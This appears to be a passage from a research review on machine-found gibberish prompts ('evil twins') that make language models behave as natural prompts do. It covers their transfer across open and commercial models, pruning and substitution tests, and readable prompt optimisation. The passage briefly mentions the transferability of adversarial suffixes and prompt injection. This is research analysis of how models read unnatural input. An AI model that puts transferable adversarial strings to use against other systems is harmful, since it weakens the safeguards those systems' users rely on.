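Vicuna and LLaMA 2 date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The broadest repeat of the evil-twins search, a 2025 paper by Melamed and colleagues, covers 17 open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families. They ran the search on 1,200 prompts per model for up to 500 rounds, stopped early if the distance fell to 5, and kept strings with a final distance of 10 or less. Across all models, about three quarters of the searches produced such a string. The share ranged from 96% for base Gemma 2 2B to 44% for base Qwen2.5-1.5B.

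The phenomenon is therefore not limited to Vicuna. But a limit of 10 is loose enough to admit GPT-4's rewording of the listening request and its guess at the customer service request. The paper also shares some researchers with the original.

Larger models seem to be harder to match. Among base models, the share fell from 74% to 53% between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, and from 95% to 74% between the smallest and largest SmolLM2. The pattern is less regular among instruction-tuned models, with no real difference between the two sizes of Qwen2.5. All the searches had the same number of rounds, so the larger models might only need longer searches.

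The more recent searches by Nando Tezoh and colleagues matched single answers instead of whole distributions. None of these newer experiments used models with more than three billion parameters. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to the memory and computation the search requires. On the closed commercial models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders can only try strings they found on other models.

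## Transfer between models

A gradient-guided search uses one model's weights, so the string it returns may work only because of some accident in those weights. Running the string on other models tests this. If it also works on models from other developers, it must rely on something they share with the first. There are several candidates:

- **Training text.** Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, so different models may learn the same odd associations between tokens, including some that no reader would notice.
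- **Tokenizer.** Two models with the same tokenizer receive the string as the same tokens.
- **A common ancestor.** Many models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model and keep much of what it learned.
- **Keywords.** The string may still contain enough recognisable words for any good reader of English to guess the request.

Odd associations from the training text would be the most interesting explanation, because models would then share a way of reading that people lack. Keywords would be the least interesting, because people can use them too. The explanations also differ in which models they predict a string will transfer to best. These should be the source model's relatives if ancestry matters most, or models that are good at making sense of broken English, whoever built them, if keywords do.

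### Vicuna's strings on other chat models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-started strings they had found on Vicuna-7B to thirteen other chat models and had GPT-4 grade the responses in the same way as Vicuna's. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Faithful | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
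| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Claude 3 Haiku was the only one of the thirteen models to answer fewer than half of the requests faithfully. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 2 and uses the same tokenizer, yet Llama2-7b-chat gave only two more faithful answers than GPT-4. A shared ancestor or tokenizer is therefore not necessary for transfer. The models related to Vicuna did get the lowest rating less often, but that may reflect a difference in how models respond to unclear prompts, since a model that replies to gibberish by asking what the user meant gets the lowest rating even if it could have guessed.

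Gemini Pro gave more faithful answers than Vicuna did, which is hard to explain if the strings exploit a quirk of Vicuna. Keywords in the strings easily explain it, since many of the warm-started strings still contain pieces of GPT-4's readable guesses. For example, the string for a request about problems that could arise from using AI contains "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI", in that order.

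The ratings are also a looser test than the distance between two prompts, since a response on the right topic can pass even if the original request would rarely have produced it. Melamed and colleagues also didn't test the same models on the shuffled words of each request, or on its keywords alone. The experiment therefore shows that the strings convey the request to other models, but they may do so only through the words of the request that the search left in place.

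### Small to large, or large to small?

Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer within the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. They ran cold-started searches for 100 sentences on each of seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each string, they divided its distance from the original sentence on the new model by its distance on the source model. Calculated from the average distances, this ratio is about 2.1 from the smallest model to the largest and 0.9 in the other direction. They concluded that strings transfer very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large.

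By contrast, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *RLPROMPT* that gibberish prompts did as well or better when moved from smaller models to larger ones, but lost a lot of accuracy in the other direction. They used reinforcement learning to find two-token prompts for judging film reviews, then moved the prompts between versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

Both papers compared a prompt's score on the new model with its score on the source model. The score was a distance in the Pythia experiment, where lower is better, and accuracy in the classifier experiment. Both measures tend to increase with model size whatever the prompt, so moving a prompt to a larger model tends to look like a loss in the Pythia experiment and a gain in the classifier experiment.

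The effect of size largely drops out if one keeps the receiving model fixed and compares its own prompts with the imported ones.

| Receiving model | With its own prompts | With the other model's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M (distance) | 16.2 | 20.9, from Pythia 6.9B |
| Pythia 6.9B (distance) | 19.7 | 22.5, from Pythia 410M |
| RoBERTa-base (accuracy) | 88.2% | 84.6%, from RoBERTa-large |
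| RoBERTa-large (accuracy) | 90.7% | 89.9%, from RoBERTa-base |

In both of these pairs, the larger model loses less by using the smaller model's prompts than the smaller model does by using the larger one's. The same is true of eight of the ten possible pairs among the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, so Melamed and colleagues' headline result comes mostly from their ratio. The smallest models are an exception. On Pythia 6.9B, strings from Pythia 70M are 8.7 further from the original than the larger model's own strings, compared with 4.7 in the other direction. Similarly, RoBERTa-large lost 13.5 percentage points with prompts from a distilled RoBERTa (a small model trained to imitate the full one), while the distilled model lost only 1.7 with prompts from RoBERTa-large.

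Neither experiment is a demanding test of equivalence. The Pythia strings were poor twins even on their own models, with average distances of 13 to 21. In the film-review task, the model only chooses between two fixed words, such as "great" and "terrible", so the prompt has little to specify. That may be why RoBERTa-large reached 90.5% accuracy with GPT-2 Medium's prompts, almost as high as with its own, although the two are different types of model. Transfer can fail even on this task, as GPT-2 Large reached only 59.8% with the distilled RoBERTa's prompts, when guessing would give about 50%.

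How well a prompt transfers seems to depend more on the particular pair of models than on which is larger. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports the same for readable prompts on 559 chess puzzles. Several recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved with prompts optimised for other models, but the benefit depended on the pair. Researchers disagree about how well attack strings transfer. Ball and Hasrati (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call their transfer well established, but *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports a steep loss of effect for some methods.

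### What the transferable prompts contain

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on fifteen models and used the LAMA facts to test each model's five-token prompts on the others. The set included masked models, left-to-right models, and models like T5 that process a whole input before generating an output.

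The prompts found on BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, worked best on that model and less well on models that resembled it less. They scored 50.1% on BERT-base, 47.0% on BERT-large, 37.8% on RoBERTa-large and 18.3% on the largest GPT-2. Averaged over all fifteen models, they scored 26.9%, the same as always giving the most common answer for each relation. They still beat the hand-written templates on twelve of the fourteen other models. This may be partly because some prompts hinted at the usual answer, since a prompt that contains "Antarctica" will make almost any model more likely to answer "Antarctica".

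Prompts from larger source models tended to lose more accuracy on other models, with a correlation of 0.6. Rakotonirina and colleagues measured the loss against the receiving model's own prompts, which avoids the problem with the Pythia ratio. They say they have no clear explanation for the correlation. One possibility is that the search did badly on some of the larger models. On the two largest versions of GPT-2, AutoPrompt's prompts scored lower than the hand-written templates even on the model that produced them, and prompts that work poorly on their source model can't be expected to work well on others.

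They also tried using two models in the search, one to propose candidate tokens and the other to choose among them, but this didn't always improve transfer. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2 Medium choosing, it fell to 16.0%, from 18.9% with T5-large alone.

The more transferable prompts look much like the others. For the place where someone died, the search on BERT-base returned "[X]lland flees exilelessly downtown [Y]", and the search with both models returned "[X] teaches modelling frescoes downtown in [Y]". Rakotonirina and colleagues tested four guesses about what makes such prompts transfer:

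- **More real words.** Different tokenizers may split an invented word like "slalomgraphers" differently. The share of real English words was 86.0% in the more transferable prompts and 81.7% in those from BERT-base alone. But prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 Medium together had an even higher share, 88.6%, and hardly transferred better than BERT-base's own.
- **Less dependence on word order.** After shuffling, the more transferable prompts kept 28% of their accuracy on BERT-base, compared with 23% for the others. Order clearly mattered for both.
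- **Information spread more evenly over the tokens.** Deleting the last token did less damage to the more transferable prompts.
- **Closer in meaning to the hand-written templates.** This guess was wrong. Prompts that were closer in meaning did work better on the model used to find them, but the more transferable prompts were further from the templates than BERT-base's own.

Three of the guesses therefore fit the data, but none of the three properties has been shown to cause transfer. The paper also contains a clear case of transfer through a common ancestor. Soft prompts scored below 5% when moved between unrelated models, but between 12% and 41% between a model and its distilled version. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that this is because the distilled models started training with the original models' embeddings. Token strings can transfer without this shared starting point, since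 each model looks up its own embeddings for the text.

### Strings that models can translate back into English

Duan and colleagues make the strongest claim about transfer. They argue that gibberish strings contain features that language models in general can use, rather than being just glitches of particular models. They count a string as equivalent to an English text if a model can translate it back into that text, and they search for strings that both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B can translate.

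The algorithm proposes token swaps for each of these two models, using that model's gradients and tokenizer. It then converts the candidates to text and keeps the one that works best for both models together, so a string that works with only one tokenizer is unlikely to be chosen. As a check, Duan and colleagues had the strings translated back. The translation matched the original exactly for 56% of the short passages about invented entities and 66% of the arithmetic stories, so many of the strings are only approximately equivalent even by this definition.

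Five models that were not used in the search then received the strings, followed by questions in plain English. The control was again the shuffled words from which the search started.

| Average accuracy on the five new models | Original | Shuffled words | Searched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Simple arithmetic stories | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

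The search therefore added about 26 points on the facts and 27 on the arithmetic for models whose weights it never used. This is better evidence than the evil-twin ratings because the control contains all the original words, so the improvement must come from their arrangement or from the tokens the search added.

However, the size of the improvement depends on the format. When Duan and colleagues sent the string in one message and the question in the next, the lead on arithmetic fell to 18 points, while the lead on facts stayed at about 26.

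On arithmetic, the strings also worked better on the new models (0.54) than on the two used in the search (0.31). Of the new models, Llama-3-70B did best, with 75% right. As with Gemini Pro and the evil twins, a more capable model seems to make better use of damaged text, whether or not the search targeted it.

The strings still contain some words from the original text. The garbled version of a story about Carly, who collected starfish, includes her name, "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14, scattered among fragments of German and computer code. Duan and colleagues also tried a search that started without the original words and was not allowed to use them, and they report that the resulting strings performed far worse. This is the closest the paper comes to directly testing the keyword explanation, and the result supports it.

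Duan and colleagues found similar evidence when they deleted one token at a time and measured how much each deletion changed Llama-3-8B's hidden state at the end of the string. Tokens from the original text usually had more effect than the added ones. They also found that the model's internal representation of a garbled text became more similar to that of the original after the model read the question's keywords, so the question may help the model put the words in order. If asked how many arms Carly's animals have altogether, even a human reader could make a reasonable guess at which numbers to multiply.

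Duan and colleagues argue against the keyword explanation by comparing the searched strings with shortened stories, which keep only the most influential tokens in their original order. The shortened stories did much worse. With 70% of the tokens kept, Llama-3-70B solved only 24% of the problems. But the shortening could remove information needed for the answer. Their 70% version of Carly's story, for example, omits the number 14, which makes the problem unsolvable. A better control would keep every number and content word and drop only words like "the" and "with".

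### Training on gibberish instructions

Duan and colleagues also used gibberish as training data. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and searched for a gibberish version of each, leaving the answers in normal English. Then they fine-tuned three base models on these pairs. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions, judged by GPT-4o, the models trained on gibberish won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

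A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, so Duan and colleagues also trained models with random tokens as instructions, and with no instructions at all. The table gives average accuracy on MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests.

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Gibberish | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
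| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, leaving out the instructions lowered scores by only two to four points, so even ineffective gibberish would have scored close to readable instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B even did better with no instructions (57.9%) or random ones (56.3%) than with readable (54.5%) or gibberish ones (55.2%). The result for Llama-3-70B is more convincing because readable instructions raised its score by about 13 points over none, and gibberish ones kept almost all of that gain.

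The remaining claim is that gibberish instructions give a model information about the answers that random tokens don't. This is less surprising when the gibberish contains words from the original instructions. The training experiment lacks the shuffled-word control that was useful in the transfer test, so it can't show whether the search contributed anything.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled arithmetic problems and tested them on new garbled problems. These models got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable problems. So the search garbles text in ways consistent enough for a model to learn to read it better, perhaps by learning which kinds of token to ignore.

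### What successful transfer rules out

These strings can't work only through accidents in one model's weights, because the evil twins and Duan and colleagues' strings also worked on commercial models with different weights and tokenizers from the models used to find them. But this transfer doesn't show that the models share a hidden language, because keywords that survive in the strings would also produce it. The best results on new models came from searches that started with readable text or with the original words. By contrast, Batorski and colleagues found that readable prompts unrelated to the task generally transfer poorly, as expected if transfer depends mostly on words about the task.

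A failed transfer is also ambiguous. The string may have exploited a quirk of the original model, the new model's tokenizer may have split it differently, or the new model may have responded with a clarifying question instead of a guess. A string that works on unrelated models and contains nothing a person could connect with the request would be better evidence that models share a non-human way of reading. The 26 points that the search added over shuffled words are weaker evidence, because the strings it produced still contain many of the original words, and the search may have made them easier to piece together.

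## What the tokens do inside the model

Surviving keywords could explain much of the transfer between models, but most of the tokens in these strings don't look like keywords. Researchers can test what a token contributes by deleting, replacing or moving it and checking whether the output changes. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues did all three to 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B, and repeated the main tests on five other models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

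The researchers started with Wikipedia passages that break off in mid-sentence and let Pythia finish each one, always picking the most probable next token. They dropped cases where Pythia's ending resembled the real one, because the model might have memorised the passage. Then they used greedy coordinate search to find ten tokens that would make Pythia write the same ending, and kept only the strings that reproduced it exactly within 50 rounds of search. The endings averaged 8.4 tokens. Unlike Vicuna's evil twins, each string only has to match a single continuation.

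### Deleting tokens

The pruning test removes each token in turn, keeps a shorter string that still produces the exact continuation, and repeats until every further deletion changes the output. This shortened 73% of the strings by an average of 2.6 tokens each, removing about a fifth of all the tokens in the set. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and odd characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those kept.

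Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues think the deleted tokens are mostly a by-product of the fixed length, because the search has to fill all ten slots. In their tests, longer strings had more useless tokens, and shorter ones usually failed to produce the target. Pruning shortened 86% of the strings for Pythia-12B, 60% for each of three other models, and only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one instruction-tuned model in the group.

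The paper says the model ignores the deleted tokens, but the test doesn't show that. Suppose deleting a token lowers the probability of the model's preferred next word from 0.9 to 0.51, and one other word gets the rest. The preferred word is still the most likely, so the continuation stays the same and the test counts the token as useless. But the distance between the two distributions is 0.35 at that one word, and the differences can add up over a full answer.

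The last token is almost always necessary. In a left-to-right model it comes directly before the first word of the continuation, and it usually fits that word well. For example, one string ends in "they" and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues". Another ends in "Julies" and the continuation begins with "parents". Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this against the Pile, Pythia's training text. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur there, but the pair that joins the string to its continuation is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary prose.

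### One string, token by token

One of the strings in the paper is:

> pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "

Pythia continues the string with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The Wikipedia passage that originally led to this sentence introduces a quotation from a critic at *Slant Magazine* and also ends in an opening quotation mark. The table's second column gives the result of the pruning test, and the third is only a guess based on reading the string.

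| Token | Dispensable? | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| pulls | no | unclear |
| proper | yes | padding |
| Ryan | no | perhaps a name for the reviewer |
| SP | yes | padding |
| 184 | yes | padding |
| critics | no | sets the topic |
| Mat | yes | padding |
| ? (an unprintable character) | yes | padding |
| embry | no | unclear |
| " | no | starts a quotation |

Without the padding, five tokens remain: pulls, Ryan, critics, embry and the quotation mark. A person seeing only these might guess that a critic is about to say something, but not that the critic is talking about a film, or that the film is a mess. Pythia adds those details, probably because the sentence is a stock phrase in film reviews. Two of the five tokens have no obvious connection to the sentence, yet removing either one changes it.

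### Fillers and key tokens

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tested how specific each remaining token has to be by replacing it with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. For 76% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The median number of such substitutes was 15, but a few tokens had so many that the average was 303.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues call tokens with few substitutes key tokens. Their substitutes tend to be related to them in meaning, so "Irish" can replace "Ireland" and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". The relation is often loose, as when "meeting", "leaving" or "remaining" replaces "forming". Tokens with many substitutes are fillers, and their substitutes often have nothing to do with one another. Word fragments, numbers and common surnames such as Moore and Smith turn up most often. The researchers suspect that some of these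 slots require a number or a name, but that any number or name will do. If so, these fillers still carry a little information.

Sometimes replacing a token changes a single word of the continuation, and the change can make sense. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In another, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" turned a remark about the colour of a mushroom into one about the colour of a face. If this were typical, the model would be combining the meanings of separate tokens, much as it does with a sentence.

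The measured tendency is weak, though. Among the single-word changes, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. Single-word changes made up only about 3% of the total, so most replacements provide no evidence for or against compositionality.

The four researchers judged which tokens mattered while they could see the continuation, and their judgements fit these counts. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes. The median for unimportant tokens is 15 in the paper's main text and 35 in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, since 15 is the median for all tokens. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four researchers agreed 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each had flipped a coin.

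### Influence scores

An exact continuation is a yes-or-no test. Melamed and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, measured the effect of deleting a token on the whole distribution of continuations. They scored token *i* of a prompt *p* by

$$s_i = D(p \,\|\, p_{-i}),$$

where *p*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the prompt without that token and *D* is the same distance that defines evil twins. The table gives the three highest scores for two natural prompts and their gibberish counterparts. The first pair comes from the small model trained on children's stories, and the second from Pythia-1.4B.

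| Prompt | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop (14.8) | Tom (7.7) | played (2.1) |
| Its gibberish counterpart | full stop (16.2) | Bee (2.8) | dancers (0.7) |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop (4.0) | Construct (2.0) | book (1.7) |
| Its gibberish counterpart | "?)." (3.7) | URL (2.7) | ":**" (0.8) |

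In all four, the last token is punctuation and has the highest score. Without the full stop, the model would first have to finish the sentence about Tom, so continuations that start a new sentence become far less probable. A score of 14.8 means that a typical one becomes about 2.7 million times less probable. Punctuation therefore matters largely because it is in the last position.

Punctuation was the most common category at the top rank only in the base models. In the instruction-tuned models, nouns were the most common category at every rank. One likely reason is that the chat template adds text after the user's words, so the string's last token is no longer the last token in the input.

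The gibberish counterpart of the sentence about Tom also contains the word "Tom". The name has the second-highest score in the original sentence, but deleting it from the gibberish matters no more than deleting "dancers". A word from the original can therefore survive in a string while contributing little to its effect, so the keywords a reader recognizes may not explain why the string works.

### Rare tokens

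Gibberish prompts also use rarer tokens than natural prompts. For the two models whose training text they could search, Melamed and colleagues calculated how evenly each set of prompts uses its tokens, where 1 means every token appears equally often. Natural prompts scored 0.71 on the children's stories model and 0.80 on Pythia-1.4B, while gibberish scored 0.90 and 0.93. Ordinary text repeats a small number of very common words much more than gibberish does.

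Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give a stronger signal during the search. Researchers already know of "glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that models respond to them erratically. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search over the whole vocabulary will often pick one unless something prevents it. Comparing the strings with random draws from the vocabulary would show whether the search picks rare tokens more often than chance.

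There is some evidence that models predict rare tokens differently from common ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) switched off individual neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. About 1% of the neurons had an outsized effect on how well the models predicted rare tokens, and no such group stood out for common ones. However, predicting a rare token is a different task from reading one in a prompt. Liu and colleagues also excluded the rarest tokens, which probably include under-trained ones, because their results for these were inconsistent.

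### Does word order matter?

The shuffling test by Rakotonirina and colleagues showed that token order matters for AutoPrompt's strings, though many unnatural prompts look like unordered lists. Researchers disagree about whether order matters more for machine-made prompts than for natural ones.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) shuffled the tokens of AutoPrompt's prompts and a hand-written prompt for natural language inference on RoBERTa-large, and found that token order matters.

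| Dataset | AutoPrompt | Shuffled | Hand-written | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 68.3% | 54.2% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| MNLI | 37.7% | 34.3% | 65.5% | 59.3% |

The comparison is much less informative than it looks. The hand-written prompt consisted only of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, placed around the two sentences and the gap for the answer, so rearranging it could hardly change its meaning. Ishibashi and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on this prompt, so the model had already learned the task, and on CB it kept 94.6% accuracy with all three marks deleted. On MNLI, AutoPrompt's accuracy could not fall far, because guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. The relative loss there was nearly the same for both kinds of prompt.

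Melamed and colleagues made a more even comparison for evil twins. They shuffled each natural prompt and its gibberish counterpart, then measured how far each moved from its own unshuffled version. The table shows how often the natural prompt moved further.

| Model | Start of the search | Natural prompt more sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | cold | 100% |
| Phi-2 | warm | 97% |
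| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | warm | 84% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | cold | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | cold | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | warm | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | warm | 25% |

Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, but the 95% interval for the warm-started strings is 29% to 48%, so those strings seem slightly more sensitive to order than the natural requests.

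The paper doesn't explain why model families differ. One possible reason is that Pythia and Phi-2 are base models, while the others have had instruction tuning. A base model continues a scrambled sentence with more scrambled text, so shuffling a natural prompt changes its output completely. An instruction-tuned model can often still interpret a scrambled request and answer it, so shuffling changes its output less.

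Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling either kind of prompt on Pythia-6.9B left almost no overlap with the original continuation. On BLEU, where 1 is a perfect match, shuffled gibberish scored 0.03 and shuffled natural text 0.02, so both kinds of prompt depend heavily on order. This seems to contradict the Pythia result, but the scores are too close to zero to show which kind is more sensitive to order. Melamed and colleagues' distance has no such floor, so it is the better measure of relative sensitivity.

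Keeping the last token in place while shuffling the rest raised the BLEU score for gibberish only from 0.03 to 0.06, so the earlier tokens did not behave like the unordered set of keywords that Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected. This may be because shuffling breaks up short sequences, such as the fragments of a single word. Of the neighbouring token pairs that also occur together in the Pile, 60.5% are more common there in the string's order than in reverse.

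### Why replacement tests disagree

In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few meaningful tokens in a gibberish prompt drive the output while the garbled ones have no effect. They replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt, one at a time, with the "unknown" token, a placeholder for text that a tokenizer can't represent. This generally disrupted gibberish prompts more than natural ones. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, almost all the tokens in the gibberish had some effect. The researchers concluded that gibberish prompts depend on all their tokens in a way that natural prompts don't.

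This is compatible with three quarters of the tokens having substitutes, because the substitutes are usually a small share of the 10,000 common tokens tried. The average is 303, so a common token picked at random preserves the continuation about 3% of the time. For a token with the median number of substitutes, the figure is 0.15%. The paper's colour-coded examples count a token as a filler if it has more than 50 substitutes, so more than 99% of replacements can fail even for a filler. A token can therefore have a substitute among the 10,000 and still fail a test that tries only one particular replacement.

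The unknown token is also an odd replacement. A byte-pair vocabulary can usually spell out any text from smaller pieces, so this placeholder rarely or never appears in training, and its embedding may carry very little information. Replacing a token with it removes the original but also inserts something strange. Deletion inserts nothing, and Melamed and colleagues' later paper, which used deletion, found that most tokens in gibberish have little influence. The two measures of damage also differ, because a distance between distributions registers any shift in probability, including shifts too small to change the most probable continuation.

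The choice of replacement therefore explains much of the disagreement about whether gibberish contains expendable tokens. It doesn't explain why replacing tokens harms gibberish more than natural text when the replacement and the measure are the same. The likely reason is that natural text is more redundant. "Describe the star formation process" is still clear without "the". A search that has to fit everything into a few tokens leaves less redundancy.

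### The same tests on natural text

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned the Wikipedia passages they had started from, which supports the redundancy explanation.

| Pruning on Pythia-6.9B | Gibberish | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that lost at least one token | 73% | over 99.5% |
| Share of all tokens removed | about 20% | 61% |

The passages are longer, at about 39 tokens, but the test deleted tokens near their ends as well as their beginnings. In 95% of the passages, it could remove at least one of the last ten tokens. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third". The test removed "the Government for", and Pythia still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". After pruning, many of the passages read like telegrams or lists of words.

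Other findings also hold for natural prompts. The last token is even more decisive in natural text than in gibberish. Natural prompts contain key tokens that a few related tokens can replace, and fillers that many unrelated tokens can replace. A single token dominates natural prompts in Melamed and colleagues' influence scores.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that gibberish works through general properties of how language models process text. Pruning is the best evidence for this. If models needed grammatical sentences, deleting 61% of a passage would have changed the output, and it didn't. A model that responds the same way to a sentence and to its pruned remains can already process ungrammatical text, which makes its response to gibberish less surprising. The results fit this conclusion but don't prove it, since deletions can affect two kinds of prompt similarly even when the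 model processes them differently.

### Different units for similar answers

Different kinds of prompts look less alike inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, whose units are active for some inputs and not others. Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units were active when two OPT models answered factual questions with hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt's strings and soft prompts. For any two prompts on the same relation, they divided the number of units active for both by the number active for either. Prompts of the same kind shared between 33% and 66% of their active units, while prompts of different kinds shared 13% to 26%.

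A simple classifier could also identify the kind of prompt from the active units in any single layer, even on relations it hadn't seen in training. Pairs of hand-written prompts that shared more units also gave the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.60 on OPT-1.3b. The correlation was 0.13 for pairs of one hand-written prompt and one AutoPrompt string. A string can evidently lead to the same answers as a sentence through largely different units.

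Kervadec and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language. They looked for units typical of each kind of prompt and listed the vocabulary entries that activated them most strongly. Units typical of hand-written prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "really". In the smaller model, units typical of AutoPrompt's strings responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "handler". Only four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt's strings, but looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, ordinary words were more common on the list, and the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher.

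The experiment also lacks a comparison with jumbled text that doesn't work as a prompt. Random tokens or shuffled sentences might activate much the same units as AutoPrompt's strings. If so, the low overlap would be due to the jumbling and have little to do with why the strings work. A terse keyword query would be another useful comparison, since models probably saw plenty of those in training.

Melamed and colleagues (2025) went further and altered the activations. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish gibberish from natural prompts using a model's activations at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even when given only a few activations. But the two kinds of prompt often end in different tokens, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the ending. In a control test, Melamed and colleagues also report that probes could barely tell natural prompts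 from random ones, which is puzzling because Cherepanova and Zou found that the two form separate clusters in LLaMA2-7B.

A probe can show that activations differ between gibberish and natural prompts, but not that the model uses the difference. Melamed and colleagues therefore set the activations that best distinguish the two to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. They had expected the predictions for gibberish to change more. Zeroing these activations changed the predictions more than zeroing random ones did, but in most layers the effect was about equal for both kinds of prompt. If these activations belonged to a separate pathway for gibberish, zeroing them should have changed the predictions for gibberish more.

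They also converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, to see where the predictions for the two prompts in a pair become similar. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, they tended to differ from the beginning. The early similarity in the instruction-tuned models may again be due to the chat template, which would make the last token identical for both prompts. Some convergence by the end was inevitable, because Melamed and colleagues had kept only pairs with similar outputs, but it could have happened in earlier layers.

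## Readable prompts written by language models

Token searches return gibberish partly because most of them don't favour ordinary text. A language model can also write the candidate prompts. The model proposes several wordings, a program scores them on examples of the task, and the model revises the best ones. The resulting instructions are readable, but they don't always work for the reasons a reader would assume.

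### One round of ProTeGi

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced a method called ProTeGi that imitates gradient descent in words. Suppose the task is to find complaints among customer emails, and the starting prompt is "Is this email a complaint?" One round goes like this:

1. **Run.** A model labels a batch of emails using the prompt, and the program collects the errors. One is "My kettle arrived broken, could you send another?", which the model labelled "no".
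2. **Criticise.** The program shows a model the prompt and four of the errors, and asks what is wrong with the prompt. One reply might be that it doesn't say whether a polite request counts as a complaint. Pryzant and colleagues call this criticism a "gradient".
3. **Edit.** The model rewrites the prompt to fix that flaw: "Does this email report a problem with an order, however politely?"
4. **Paraphrase.** The model rewords the new prompt in a couple of ways, in case another wording works better.
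5. **Select.** The program tests the candidates and keeps the best four for the next round. This is the beam search that HotFlip used, with whole prompts in place of altered news stories.

In the paper's experiments, each group of four errors led to four criticisms, and each criticism led to one edit and two paraphrases, making twelve new prompts. The program kept eight at random for each prompt in the beam, so it had up to 32 candidates to test in each round.

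Testing them all on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats selection as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One version gives the next test to the prompt *p* with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}},$$

where *Q*(*p*) is the prompt's score so far, *N*(*p*) is the number of examples it has been tested on, *t* is the number of tests so far, and *c* controls how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one prompt has labelled 16 of 20 emails correctly and another 3 of 4. With *c* = 0.2, their values are 0.88 and 0.93. The second prompt gets the next email despite its lower score, because four emails say little about how good it is.

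Six rounds of ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks, measured by F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Pryzant and colleagues seem to have reported the best test score among the four final prompts. With only 150 test examples, the highest-scoring of four equally good prompts will usually look better than it is.

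### What APE, OPRO and GEPA change

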